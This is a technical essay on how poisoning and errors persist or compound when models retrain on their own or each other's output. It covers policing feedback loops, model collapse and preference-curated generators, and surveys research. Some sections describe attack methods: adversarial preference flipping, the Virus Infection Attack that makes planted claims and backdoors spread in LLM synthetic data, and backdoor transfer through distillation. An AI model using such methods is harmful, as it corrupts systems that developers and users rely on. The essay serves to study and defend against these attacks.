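Discarding records removes old corruption but gives newly planted records more influence. In the example of 100 visits, one false record from the black district would make up 1 of 21 records, or 4.8%. After the discarding, it survives 90% of the time while most honest records disappear, so it makes up about 20% of what remains. A police force could limit this by rejecting any supposed patrol discovery from a district that no officer visited that day. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in both districts, and they acknowledge that the correction may fail otherwise.

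### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues' theory covers any system whose model affects its own data, whether or not it concerns policing. Their condition for convergence uses the same ε, β and γ as the earlier limit on ρ, with these exact definitions:

- Sensitivity ε: if two models' parameters are a distance Δ apart, the data they produce is at most εΔ apart. The measure for the data is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
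- Smoothness β: moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss by at most β.
- Strong convexity γ: moving the parameters by one unit changes the gradient by at least γ.

Suppose two models start a distance Δ apart and are both retrained. Their data differs by at most εΔ, so the gradients differ by at most βεΔ for any given parameters. Moving the parameters by βεΔ/γ is enough to cancel that difference, so the two retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)·Δ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining brings all models to the same stable point.

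The argument applies to any two starting models, including a poisoned one and a clean one, so εβ/γ is an upper limit on the carry-over factor of a single corruption. Where the condition holds, a single corruption therefore cannot compound. If εβ/γ is 0.5, a corruption of 0.4 falls to at most 0.0125 after five retrainings. If it is 0.9, the corruption may take 22 retrainings to fall to a tenth of its original size.

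Where it fails, Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which corruption does compound. A model predicts one number, θ, and the outcome is always 1 + εθ. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, and retraining gives

θ(t+1) = 1 + ε·θ(t)

If an attacker raises θ once by 0.1, the gap between the poisoned and clean models shrinks when ε is 0.5 and stays at 0.1 when ε is 1. When ε is 1.2, the gap reaches 0.62 after ten retrainings and keeps growing.

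But with ε at 1.2, a clean model that starts at 0 reaches about 26 after the same ten retrainings, so the operator has a much larger problem than a gap of 0.62. The push would decide the outcome only if the model started at −5, the one value that retraining leaves unchanged, and any chance error would also push it away from there. A small attack on a strongly unstable loop is therefore of limited use, since ordinary noise would usually set off the same failure first. The attacker has an advantage only if he can push the model in a direction in which honest data hardly varies.

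Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation with credit data on 18,357 people, who could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less likely to default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when people adjusted little and failed to converge when they adjusted a lot. When retraining failed in a version with two features, the model jumped back and forth instead of drifting ever further away.

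Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee that retraining converges requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't generally have. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can converge without that property, under a slightly different assumption about how the data responds to the model.

### Attackers who keep going

A continuing attack can keep a model corrupted even when the loop is stable. In the same example with ε at 0.5, the clean model settles at 2. If an attacker supplies 5% of the data, always with an outcome of 10, each retraining moves the model from θ to 0.95(1 + 0.5θ) + 0.5. The first poisoned retraining moves it from 2 to 2.4, and later ones bring it to about 2.76, where it levels off. Feedback has therefore nearly doubled the initial shift, from 0.4 to about 0.76. Once the attacker stops, the remaining shift halves with every retraining.

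Lee and Zrnic prove a limit on the total damage over many cycles. They consider seasons, markets and other outside changes rather than attacks, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who causes a change. If q is the limit on the carry-over factor and L measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move, the extra loss, added up over all cycles, is at most

L/(1 − q) × (initial distance from the stable point + total movement of the stable point)

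A single push increases only the first term in the brackets. If L is 1 and q is 0.8, a push of 0.1 can add at most 0.5 to the total loss, however many times the operator retrains. An attacker who changes the poisoned data every cycle keeps moving the stable point, so the limit grows for as long as the changes continue.

In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025) study systems, such as recommenders and chatbots, that influence the preferences of the users they learn from. They assume an attacker can replace a share ν of the training data with anything. Their defence estimates each training gradient in a way that limits the influence of extreme values. They prove that retraining then converges to an approximately stable policy, with an error of at most a constant times √ν.

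The corruption therefore levels off, but the guaranteed limit shrinks only with the square root of the attacker's share. Cutting that share a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, lowers the limit only tenfold. The proof also requires the system to keep trying every available action in every situation, which it can do by making some choices at random. A bank applies the same principle when it lends to a few applicants it would normally reject.

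*IndirectAD* (2025) reports that poisoning at a ratio of 0.05% made an attacker's chosen item more visible in tests on four public datasets and three recommender models. Real users might then click on the item and so promote it further, but higher exposure after poisoning doesn't show that this happens. To test whether the effect lasts, researchers could delete the fake accounts after one cycle, retrain several times on real users' responses to the recommendations, and compare the item's exposure with that in a system that never had the fake accounts. Exposure may stay high if the item is good and people like it, but ordinary retraining should lower it if users ignore the item.

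### Models that label their own data

A model can also produce its own labels within a single training run. In semi-supervised learning, a developer labels a few examples and has the model predict labels for many more. The model then trains on its sufficiently confident predictions as if they were real labels.

Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker can exploit this without labelling anything. To make the model classify a particular photograph of a dog as a bird, the attacker picks a bird picture that he knows is among the labelled examples and uploads a series of images that gradually blend it into the dog. The model learns the labelled bird first. The next image is almost identical, so the model soon labels it "bird" too, trains on that label and becomes more confident about the image after it. In one run, the model recognised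 the starting picture after about ten passes through the data, and the wrong label began to reach the target picture at around the eightieth.

Across three image datasets and three leading training methods, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when the planted images made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and 91% of the time at 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, 0.1% is about 50 images. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed the same. Each combination had only eight attempts, so differences between individual methods may be due to chance. Carlini also trained 1,600 models on different pairs of pictures, and 51% of those attacks succeeded. To save computing, these models were trained with half the unlabelled data and for a quarter of the usual time.

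The label's spread depends on the series of images having no large gaps. When Carlini placed too few images near the target, the label spread about nine-tenths of the way and stopped, and all eight attempts failed. With the same number of images spaced better, seven of eight succeeded. The attack is less reliable when the attacker knows none of the labelled images. Even with 1% of the data poisoned, only about half of those attempts produced the intended label.

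More accurate training methods were easier to attack, probably because they learn more from unlabelled data. Extra human labels sometimes made attacks less successful. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of labelled images from 40 to 4,000 cut the attack success rate from five in eight to one in eight for models trained with MixMatch, but it stayed at seven in eight for those trained with FixMatch.

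Each wrong label in the series helps to cause the next, so the error reproduces itself. But the attacker has to plant every image the error spreads through, and it stops at the target. To compound, it would have to spread to honest images that resemble the target, and then to others that resemble those. The unchanged test accuracy suggests that this didn't happen on any noticeable scale.

Carlini came closest to testing repeated retraining when he took a model trained on half of the unlabelled data and continued its training on the other half, to which he had added poisoned images amounting to 0.1% of the whole unlabelled dataset. The attack worked even better, because the attacker could examine the existing model and start from an image very close to the target that the model already labelled as he wanted. The effect on later cycles depends on what the developer keeps. If the model's guessed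 labels go into a permanent dataset, a dog mislabelled as a bird keeps that label in every later training set until someone checks it. If the developer discards the guesses but keeps the planted images, each new model trained from scratch may make the same mistake.

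## Generative models retrained on selected output of their own

A generative model produces new text or images that resemble its training data. It can therefore spread errors through examples it creates, whereas a classifier that labels its own data can spread them only to examples supplied by others. People post the generative model's output online, developers collect it with other data, and later models train on it, so errors can pass from one model to the next without an attacker.

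### The loop without an attacker

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use the term "model collapse" for the degeneration caused by training models on the output of earlier models. In early collapse, a model loses the rare content in its training data. In late collapse, it produces a narrow range of output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

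The simplest case is a model that consists only of an average and a variance (a measure of spread). The first model is fitted to 101 real numbers, and each later model is fitted only to 101 new numbers generated from the previous model's bell curve. Errors in estimating the variance balance out on average, but changes in variance multiply from one round to the next, and a fall of 20% followed by a rise of 20% leaves 96% of the original. In a typical run, the variance therefore shrinks by about 1% a round, halving after about 69 rounds and falling to a tenth after about 230. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with any fixed sample size it eventually goes to zero.

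Rare content disappears in a similar way. If a feature appears in 0.1% of a model's output and the next model trains on 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. If none does, no later model can bring it back. Without new real data, one kind of content eventually replaces all the others, and the chance that a given kind does so equals its original share. Content planted at 0.1% therefore has a 0.1% chance of taking over and a 99.9% chance of vanishing, so its expected share stays at 0.1%, as in the police urn.

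The carry-over factor ρ is 1 on average in these examples, although Shumailov and colleagues describe the errors as compounding. If an attacker raises the average of the first 101 numbers by 0.1, the later models' averages are also 0.1 higher than they would have been, and the gap doesn't grow.

A test on language started with OPT-125m, a small model released by Meta, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token passage, and the next generation trained on those continuations. Later generations predicted real text less well, though they still learned part of the task. They produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance got only slightly worse.

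### Replacing the data or adding to it

Developers rarely throw away all their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare replacing each dataset with adding to it. Their mathematical example is linear regression, which predicts a number from d features using T examples. Each model labels the next T examples, with random noise of variance σ². The first model's expected error is

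c = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

If each round's data replaces the last, the error after n rounds is c·n, as Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved. If all the data is kept, Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that it is

c·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds c·π²/6, or about 1.64c. With ten features, 111 examples a round and σ² = 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After a hundred rounds, it is 10 if the data is replaced and 0.16 if it accumulates.

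When data accumulates across rounds, round n supplies only 1/n of the dataset. Fitting the older data alone reproduces the previous model, and the new data is that model's output plus noise. The new model therefore equals the previous one plus 1/n of the new noise, so the noise's contribution to the squared error is scaled by 1/n².

This also means that accumulation doesn't remove old errors. They carry over in full from the previous model, and ρ is 1 in both arrangements. Keeping the data only makes each new error smaller, including any that an attacker introduces. Suppose an attacker poisons one round's labels so that a model trained on them alone would be off by b. If he does this in round k, the model shifts by b/k and stays shifted. If he does it every round, the shift is b(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is 2.9b after ten rounds and 5.2b after a hundred, compared with 100b after a hundred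 rounds if the data were replaced each time. The sum grows logarithmically, like the displacement of the centroid detector that keeps every point. It has no upper limit, so the bound of 1.64c holds for random noise but not for an attacker who always pushes the model in the same direction.

Experiments with neural networks mostly agree with the regression result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, then on stories written by the previous model. Replacing the old stories with the new ones increased the error in every configuration, while adding the new stories to the old ones left the error the same or lower. Dataset size alone didn't explain the difference, because replacing the stories with ever larger synthetic sets also made the models worse, though more slowly. With a model that generates faces, however,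 the error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

### What "collapse" means

Dohmatob and colleagues find in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises this as showing that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress.

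Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error stays finite over many rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as the dataset gets larger. Suppose someone estimates an average from T measurements, 0.1% of which are synthetic and too high by one standard deviation, σ. Random error contributes σ²/T to the squared error, and the synthetic data contributes (0.001σ)². With ten thousand measurements, the synthetic contribution is negligible. At a million the two are equal, and at a hundred million the synthetic contribution is a hundred times larger. Collecting more data with the same proportion of synthetic measurements then barely reduces the error, but the error isn't growing from one round to the next.

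By 2025, researchers were using "collapse" for several different outcomes. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines it as a gradual loss of performance, which would include an error that rises by 64% and then stops. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their theory, use the term only for an error that grows without limit, so a model whose error stops at 64% has avoided collapse by their definition. They list three other meanings in use: output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of flaws inherited from earlier models. A model that avoids collapse in their sense can still perform worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained only on real data.

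For a planted corruption, the relevant meaning is that retraining amplifies inherited flaws. The loops described so far don't do this systematically, because each model copies its predecessor's output without favouring any part of it.

### Selection makes favoured content compound

In practice, people choose which outputs to keep. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures picked this way. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each new model trains on outputs chosen like this.

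They give each output x a score r(x) for how much people like it. A user who sees K candidates picks candidate x with a probability proportional to e^r(x). With two candidates whose scores differ by 0.2, for example, the user picks the better one 55% of the time. If p(x) is the current model's probability of producing x, the next model's probability is p(x) multiplied by

K·e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r over the other K − 1 candidates)

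averaged over the candidates that might appear beside it. As K grows, the sum approaches K times the average of e^r over the model's output, and the update becomes

new p(x) = p(x)·e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

The average is the same for every output, so it cancels when we compare two kinds of content, A and B:

new odds of A against B = e^(r(A) − r(B)) × old odds

If A scores 0.2 higher than everything else, its odds grow by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, every round. Suppose an attacker gets A into the first training set, and A makes up 0.1% of the first model's output. Its odds then start at 1 to 999.

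| Rounds | Share of output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 5.2% |
| 30 | 29% |
| 35 | 52% |
| 40 | 75% |
| 50 | 96% |

The content's share passes 50% in round 35, although the attacker did nothing after the first round. While the content is rare, its share compounds at about 22% a round because users keep choosing it, so ρ is 1.22 without further injection. Growth slows only when little other content is left to displace.

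Each score applies to a whole picture, so an attacker could pair something people wouldn't choose with something they like. For example, the attacker might plant beautifully lit photographs of kitchens in the training data, each with the same brand of coffee on the counter. Users would pick similar generated images for their lighting, and retraining on those images would make the coffee appear more often too. But if the model also learns to produce well-lit kitchens without the coffee, the brand loses its advantage.

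Selection also removes variety. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by an amount that depends on how much the scores vary, until all remaining output has the top score. They also compare the loop with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of tuning chatbots to people's ratings. RLHF includes a penalty for departing from the original model. With many candidates, t rounds of selection have the same effect as a single RLHF run with the penalty's weight set to 1/t, so 35 rounds of mild preference are equivalent to one very aggressive run with a weight of 1/35.

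### How far the calculation can be trusted

The figure of 35 rounds assumes that each model reproduces the selected data perfectly, that users' preferences stay the same, and that every round trains only on selected output. Thirty-five rounds take eight months if a developer retrains weekly and 35 years if it retrains once a year.

Users also see only a few candidates, which weakens selection. If all other content scores equally, the formula gives these figures for the same advantage of 0.2.

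| Candidates per choice | Growth per round while rare | Rounds from 0.1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | About 72 |
| 4 | 16% | About 47 |
| Very many | 22% | 35 |

Chance can remove the content before selection has much effect. In a training set of 2,500 images, 0.1% is two or three images, which a few unlucky rounds could eliminate.

An attack may only speed up what would have happened anyway, as with the police districts that differ in crime. If the clean model already produces A 0.01% of the time, users' selections will make A more common there too, and the poisoned model is only about 12 rounds ahead. The attack changes the final outcome only if the clean model would never have produced A, or would have lost it by chance.

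Fresh real data has the largest effect. Without selection, and with a model that fits real data perfectly, Ferbach and colleagues' convergence result implies that each round multiplies old errors by the synthetic share of the training set. Selection multiplies that by the content's advantage. If a share α of every training set is real data that doesn't contain A, the carry-over factor for A while it is rare is

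ρ = (1 − α)·e^(r(A) − r(B))

With an advantage of 0.2 and many candidates, this gives the following results.

| Real data in each round | ρ while rare | What happens to the planted content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | Approaches 100% of output |
| 5% | 1.16 | Levels off at 72% |
| 10% | 1.10 | Levels off at 45% |
| 20% | 0.98 | Fades, halving about every 30 rounds |
| 50% | 0.61 | Fades, halving in less than two rounds |

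The threshold is 18% real data, or about 14% if users choose among four candidates. A stronger preference raises the threshold. At an advantage of 1, where users pick the favoured item from a pair 73% of the time, developers would need 63% real data.

The real data also has to be clean. If A makes up 0.1% of the real data and 20% of the training data is real, A levels off at about 0.8% of the model's output instead of fading. That is eight times its share of the real data. A web crawl that contains the model's earlier output doesn't count as real data, because users have already selected that output.

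Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images and they kept 2,500, using scores from an image classifier in place of users' choices. When the score was five times the classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes. In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, and the class proportions still became more and more uneven. The proportions stayed roughly even when two-thirds of each training set consisted of real photographs.

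These runs confirm the direction of the effect, but they don't test slow compounding, because aeroplanes had a large advantage and were common from the start. Their advantage was close to 5, about 25 times the 0.2 in the example above, and they made up a tenth of the initial images.

### Attackers who pose as users

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider an attacker who corrupts the selection of a model's outputs rather than the outputs themselves. For example, a company might pay people to use a competitor's image generator and pick pictures that ordinary users wouldn't want. When the competitor trains on those picks, its model drifts away from what its customers like.

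If a share φ of users are malicious and choose according to their own score s(x), then with many candidates the update becomes

new p(x) = p(x)·[(1 − φ)·e^r(x)/(average of e^r) + φ·e^s(x)/(average of e^s)]

Wei and Zhang use e^r, averaged over the model's output, to measure how well the model suits its honest users. Under this update, the measure changes in one round by

(1 − φ)·Var(e^r)/(average of e^r) + φ·Cov(e^r, e^s)/(average of e^s)

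The variance term is never negative, and it represents honest users pulling the model towards what they like. The covariance is positive if malicious users tend to favour the same outputs as honest ones and negative if they favour the opposite. If the covariance is zero or positive, the model keeps improving despite the attack. If it is negative, Wei and Zhang cannot guarantee improvement, and the measure may fall or fluctuate.

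Strong preferences give a small group a lot of influence. Suppose a model produces two styles equally often and asks users to choose between two pictures, one in each style. Honest users pick the first style 55% of the time, and malicious users pick it 12% of the time. If malicious users make up about 12% of all users, they cancel the honest majority's preference, and a larger share reverses it.

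Real data limits the damage but doesn't restore the users' preferences. Wei and Zhang prove that if a fixed share α of each training set is real, the average of e^r can fall below its value on the real data by at most an amount proportional to φ/α. This limit is five times as large with 10% real data as with 50%. If the malicious users' scores oppose the honest users' scores, the model may still end up suiting its users less well than the real data did.

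To carry out the attack, the company collects pictures from the competitor's generator and asks its own customers which picture in each pair they prefer. It trains a model of their preferences on the answers, then searches for a limited number of answers to flip. The best flips make the covariance as negative as possible without changing the learned preferences so much that the competitor notices. Trying every combination would take too long, so one version allows partial flips, optimizes them using the gradient, and then makes the most influential ones in full. Simpler versions flip the pairs whose scores differ most, or those containing a very popular or unpopular picture. Another tries many random sets of flips and keeps the one that best balances the two goals. The company repeats the process as the competitor's model changes.

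Wei and Zhang tested the attack on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, and on artificial points in eight clusters. For CIFAR-10, they assumed that users score the classes from 10 for aeroplanes down to 1 for trucks. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, and a model of users' preferences selected 25,000 for retraining. The attacker flipped 20% of the preference pairs.

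With honest choices, the average score rose steadily and the model produced more and more aeroplanes. Under the gradient attack, the score fell steadily, and by the end most images came from the least popular classes, such as horses and ships. Random flips did much less damage. The score rose slightly and then fluctuated, and results varied a lot between runs. On CIFAR-100, the score also rose with honest choices and fell throughout the attack. Image quality didn't noticeably decline.

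The exact scores after the first round show how the damage began.

| How the CIFAR-10 preferences were treated | Average score after one round |
|---|---|
| Honest | 6.36 |
| Gradient attack, attacker's preference model differs from the target's | 5.65 |
| Gradient attack, same kind of preference model | 5.60 |
| Flip pairs with the largest score difference | 5.60 |
| Flip pairs containing an extreme score | 5.56 |
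| Best compromise among random sets of flips | 5.47 |

A model that produced all ten classes equally would score 5.5. The first round of the attack therefore mostly cancelled the improvement that honest choices would have brought, and the model moved towards unpopular classes later. After one round, the simpler methods did about as well as the gradient attack, although Wei and Zhang describe them as weaker.

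Adding real data in proportions from 20% to 80% moved the classes back towards their even split in CIFAR-10. It didn't restore the preference for aeroplanes, so the attack still prevented the model from learning what users wanted.

The attacker flipped a fifth of the preferences in every round, so the steady fall in score may reflect the repeated attack rather than compounding. Wei and Zhang didn't test what happens if the attack stops partway. In their model, honest users would then start choosing aeroplanes again, so the misalignment should shrink as long as the generative model still produces some aeroplanes. ρ would be below 1 for this corruption, and real data could restore any class that had vanished.

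An attacker would get a more lasting result by promoting something honest users don't mind. Suppose 5% of users are malicious and always pick one brand of coffee when it appears among four pictures, and honest users are indifferent to the brand. While the brand is rare, its share grows by about 15% a round, although the number of malicious users stays the same. When the malicious users leave, the brand keeps the share it has reached, and if honest users like it slightly, that share continues to grow.

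### Small changes in the scores

Ferbach and colleagues assume that everyone's choices follow the same scores. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) allow people to disagree and ask how much a small change in the scores can alter the outcome.

Disagreement among users can make a rare kind of content grow faster. With many candidates, growth depends on the average of e^r over users, which gives extra weight to strong preferences. If every user gives the content an advantage of 0.2, it grows by 22% a round. If nine in ten users are indifferent and the rest give it an advantage of 2, the average advantage is still 0.2, but the content grows by 64% a round. A small group of devoted users, real or paid, can therefore have more effect than mild approval from everyone.

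Zhao and colleagues consider four regimes, with few or very many candidates, and with or without a fixed share of reference data, which can be real data or output from the original model. Without reference data, the final result is unstable, because an arbitrarily small change in scores can replace the entire output if the leading scores are close enough. For example, if A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.99, the model eventually produces only A, but if someone raises B's score by 0.02, it eventually produces only B.

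The final state can take a long time to reach. With an advantage of 0.01, going from an even split to 99% takes about 460 rounds, even with very many candidates. A company that retrains monthly would need about 38 years, and its users' tastes would probably change before then. For most systems, how fast a corruption grows therefore matters more than the final state.

Zhao and colleagues prove that retraining with few candidates is stable if the reference share α is above (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two candidates and 75% for four. They measure the difference between two models by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities the models give to any set of outputs. Each round of retraining multiplies this difference by at most K(1 − α). With four candidates and 80% reference data, the factor is at most 0.8, so the effect of a single corruption shrinks every round. If an attacker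 permanently changes scores by up to 0.1, the model's output probabilities differ from those of an uncorrupted model by at most 10 percentage points, however long retraining continues. With 90% reference data, the limit is 1.7 points.

These shares are sufficient but may be much higher than necessary. In the earlier example with four candidates, 14% real data was enough to make the planted content fade. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether retraining still stabilizes in general when the reference share is below their threshold.

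With very many candidates, they can prove stability with much less reference data, but only if the changes in the scores are small enough. A stable loop can still amplify a larger change. Suppose 10% of each training set is reference data and A makes up 0.1% of that data. A levels off at about 0.2% of the model's output if its advantage is 0.05, and at about 45% if its advantage is 0.2. Retraining settles down in both cases, but in the second, A's share compounds for a long time first.

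### Several models and changing tastes

Models also train on each other's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that exchange data, such as one that captions pictures and one that draws pictures from captions. It finds that selecting better output for one model can help that model less than if it trained alone, or make it worse in the long run, because the effects pass through the other model and return to the first.

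Stability is also harder to guarantee when models interact. Each model has a number c, the counterpart of Perdomo and colleagues' factor εβ/γ. For a single model, c only has to be below 1. For two identical models, Zhang, Wei and Zhang's condition becomes 3c/(1 − c) < 1, so c has to be below 1/4, though this condition is again only sufficient. More real data lowers c.

Users' preferences may also change as they get used to what a model produces. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses where the preferences and the model settle in this case, and how the choice of real data can steer them. It includes experiments on images and on text, using the small language model GPT-2 and a collection of news articles for the text. Wei and Zhang tested their attack only on images and artificial points, so their results don't show how well it would work on a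 language model.

Changing tastes would make ρ depend on how far the corruption has already spread. If people come to like whatever they see often, content that starts with no advantage might gain one equal to twice its share of the output. At a share of 0.1%, its odds would grow by only 0.2% a round, so it would hardly spread. At 20%, they would grow by 49% a round. An attacker would therefore need to start with a large share. If people instead get bored with what they see often, the content loses its advantage as it spreads and levels off even without any real data.

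## Corruption passed from one model to its successors

In the loops that Ferbach and colleagues analysed, content spread because users picked it. Attackers often plant something that users have no reason to pick, such as a false claim about a company or a backdoor that makes a model refuse to answer. This kind of corruption lasts only if the corrupted model generates training data from which the next model also learns it.

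Two rates measure the corruption here. The success rate is the share of relevant test prompts on which a model does what the attacker wants. The infection rate is the share of a model's synthetic answers that contain the planted text. A model can have a 100% success rate with an infection rate of almost zero.

### Why most poison stops at the first model

Suppose someone poisons a model so that it gives the mathematical constant e as 3.14 instead of about 2.718. Another developer then trains a new model on the poisoned model's answers to thousands of ordinary prompts. The error reaches the new model only if some of those prompts lead the poisoned model to mention e.

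Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found that at most 0.24% of about 4.3 million prompts from three public collections concerned the subjects of typical attacks. They then fine-tuned Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a few thousand examples, 2% of them poisoned to teach a false value of e. The model gave the false value in every test, but only 0.22% of its synthetic answers contained it. The poisoned share thus fell from 2% to 0.22% in one step, a carry-over factor ρ of 0.11. For one standard backdoor, the share fell to 0.02%, a factor of 0.01. Liang and colleagues describe the infection rate of ordinary poison as below 0.1%, though their results include values as high as 1.1%.

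The researchers argue that adding more poison wouldn't help the attacker, even if it made up 40% of the first model's data, because the second developer chooses the prompts. When they continued the process for five generations, the success rate of ordinary poison dropped sharply after the first generation.

Even a very low poisoned share could pass the behaviour on if the synthetic dataset is large. If 0.1% of prompts ask about a company that the poisoned model slanders, a set of 5,000 answers contains the slander about five times, and a set of ten million contains it about 10,000 times. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, so a model trained on the larger set might learn the slander in full, even though the share is the same in both sets. A larger set doesn't help pass on a backdoor with a rare trigger, because ordinary prompts practically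 never contain the trigger.

### Poison designed to spread

Liang and colleagues' Virus Infection Attack works despite the shortage of relevant prompts. The attacker inserts the planted sentence into ordinary answers on unrelated subjects, instead of adding separate poisoned examples, so that the model learns to write it whatever the prompt. The attacker places the sentence after a common phrase that many different continuations can follow. A language model can also write a few linking words on either side to make the sentence less conspicuous.

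| Planted behaviour | How the attacker added it | Success rate, first model | Infection rate of its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give e as 3.14 | Separate examples | 100% | 0.22% |
| | Inserted after chosen phrases | 95% | 62% |
| | Inserted with linking words | 100% | 14% |
| Call OpenAI the best technology company | Separate examples | 5% | 0.06% |
| | Inserted after chosen phrases | 68% | 88% |
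| | Inserted with linking words | 84% | 58% |
| Refuse to answer after a trigger | Separate examples | 100% | 0.02% |
| | Inserted into other answers | 58% | 57% |
| | Half separate, half inserted | 100% | 79% |

The poisoned share rose from 2% to as much as 88% in one step. Liang and colleagues report that the attack's success rate stayed stable and sometimes rose over five generations, but they show this only in a graph, without giving the numbers. The attack therefore seems to grow sharply once and then stay at about the same level.

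The first jump is puzzlingly large. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would write the planted sentence in about 2% of its answers. Liang and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes roughly such a model, so it gives no reason to expect a rate thirty or forty times as high. Until another group repeats the experiment, the high infection rates are weaker evidence than the low rates found for ordinary poison.

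The infection rate also counts answers that contradict the planted sentence. In one answer, the model wrote that e is 3.14 and added that this is actually the value of π. A successor trained on such answers might learn the correction. The test conditions also favoured the attacker, because the prompts used to generate the synthetic data came from the same collections as the poisoned examples.

### Copying a teacher's probabilities

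Developers often use distillation, which trains a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In on-policy distillation, the student writes answers and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each possible next word. The student therefore learns from the teacher's probabilities even for words that neither model wrote.

*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports that students reliably acquire a teacher's backdoor through on-policy distillation after very little exposure to the trigger. When the backdoor forced a particular label, it worked more than 90% of the time in every type of model tested. Removing harmful answers from the student's training data didn't prevent the transfer, because the teacher's probabilities on the remaining text were enough to pass on the backdoor. For models that also process images, *As Student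 Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) found that the teacher's probabilities alone didn't start the backdoor when poisoned examples fell below a certain share of the data.

A student model can get a backdoor from its teacher or directly from the training data, which in these experiments includes prompts with the trigger. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) separates the two explanations by training comparison students on the poisoned data without the teacher. In the Llama and Gemma families, these students learned the backdoor almost as well as those with a teacher, so the teacher added little. In Qwen, the teacher was essential. In terms of the recurrence, the backdoor in the Llama and Gemma students is therefore mostly fresh injection rather than carry-over, and somebody has to supply the poisoned data again for the next generation. All of these experiments cover one step,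 from teacher to student.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass between models through data unrelated to it. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded answers in the wrong format, which removed 23% to 38% of them, and trained each student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before training. They called this subliminal learning and also found it when the data was computer code or written-out reasoning, but they measured it over only one generation.

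The effect can be large. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result on this model, though the size of the effect differed somewhat. Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's sequences with artificial ones that kept only some of their statistics, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained.

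Cloud and colleagues also proved that when a student and its teacher start from the same parameters, a sufficiently small training step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's own loss.

A simplified version of the argument uses the parameters directly. Let δ be the change that turned the original model into the teacher. On any set of prompts, a small change δ alters the model's outputs by roughly Jδ, where J is a matrix that depends on the prompts and the original parameters. One training step that pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's changes its parameters by η·JᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

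δ · (η·JᵀJδ) = η·|Jδ|²

which is never negative. The student moves partly in the teacher's direction even if the prompts are all about numbers.

A hypothetical model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0. Its answers to number prompts depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends on a. Raising a to 1 creates the teacher. A student that also starts at 0 is then trained to match the teacher's numbers, which requires a + b to equal 1. Training raises both parameters equally until each is 0.5, so the student acquires half of the teacher's preference for owls. In a student with a different design, that preference might depend on a third parameter that training on number prompts doesn't change, so it would stay at 0.

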